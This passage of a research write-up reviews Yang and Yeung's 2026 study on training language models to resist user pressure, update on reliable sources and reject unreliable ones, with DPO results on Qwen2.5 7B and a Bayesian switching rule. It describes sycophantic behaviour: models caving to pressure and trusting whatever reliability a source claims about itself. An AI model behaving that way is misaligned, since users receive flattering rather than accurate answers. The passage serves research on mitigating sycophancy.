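Yang and Yeung's second, more fundamental criticism, in *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), is that a model should also reject claims from unreliable sources. They argue that training it to resist and update can't teach this, because the training labels don't depend on how reliable the source is. Changing the weights on the two goals only makes the model more or less deferential to everyone.

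They trained Qwen2.5 7B with DPO at several weights on updating:

| Weight on updating | Resists plain pressure | Updates on a reliable source | Rejects an unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 25% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |

No weight produced a model that could tell the two sources apart. At most weights, training made the model worse at this than it had been before.

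The criticism applies to Mohsin and colleagues' reward because none of its components takes the user's identity as an input. An answer earns the same reward whether the user is a student or a Nobel laureate, and whether or not the laureate's opinion is informative. But their prompts present the evidence in a passage separate from the user's pressure, so a model can learn to follow the passage and ignore the user. The model could not use this shortcut in the DPO experiment, where reliable and unreliable sources used the same wording apart from their stated reliability. The shortcut works well when the passage is trustworthy and the user's credentials can't be verified, but it fails when the user is the only source of evidence.

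Yang and Yeung's remedy is to change the data. In their new puzzles, a source contradicts the model's answer and states how often it is right, r. If the model's answer has probability p, the odds in its favour after the contradiction are

p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

The model should switch its answer only if the source's reliability is greater than the probability of the model's own answer. A source with a reliability of 0.75 should change an answer with a probability of 0.7, but not one with a probability of 0.8. After DPO on such examples, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 64% before. When it was instead fine-tuned to imitate the correct choices, it was right only 50% of the time.

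A decomposed reward could use the same idea without any new components. The trainer would write each baseline to match the answer that Bayes' rule supports, given the source's reliability. With r at 0.75, R_p and R_c would then reward switching when p is 0.7 and holding firm when p is 0.8. The fault that Yang and Yeung identify therefore lies in the choice of baselines and training examples, and a single-score reward would be just as prone to it.

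Even their improved model has a weakness that matters for sycophancy. In one test, an independent audit gave the source's true reliability, and the source then claimed a different figure. The trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. It had learned to accept whatever reliability a source claims for itself, which is the kind of claim the laureate makes. Yang and Yeung suggest that training would need examples in which the claim and the audit disagree.
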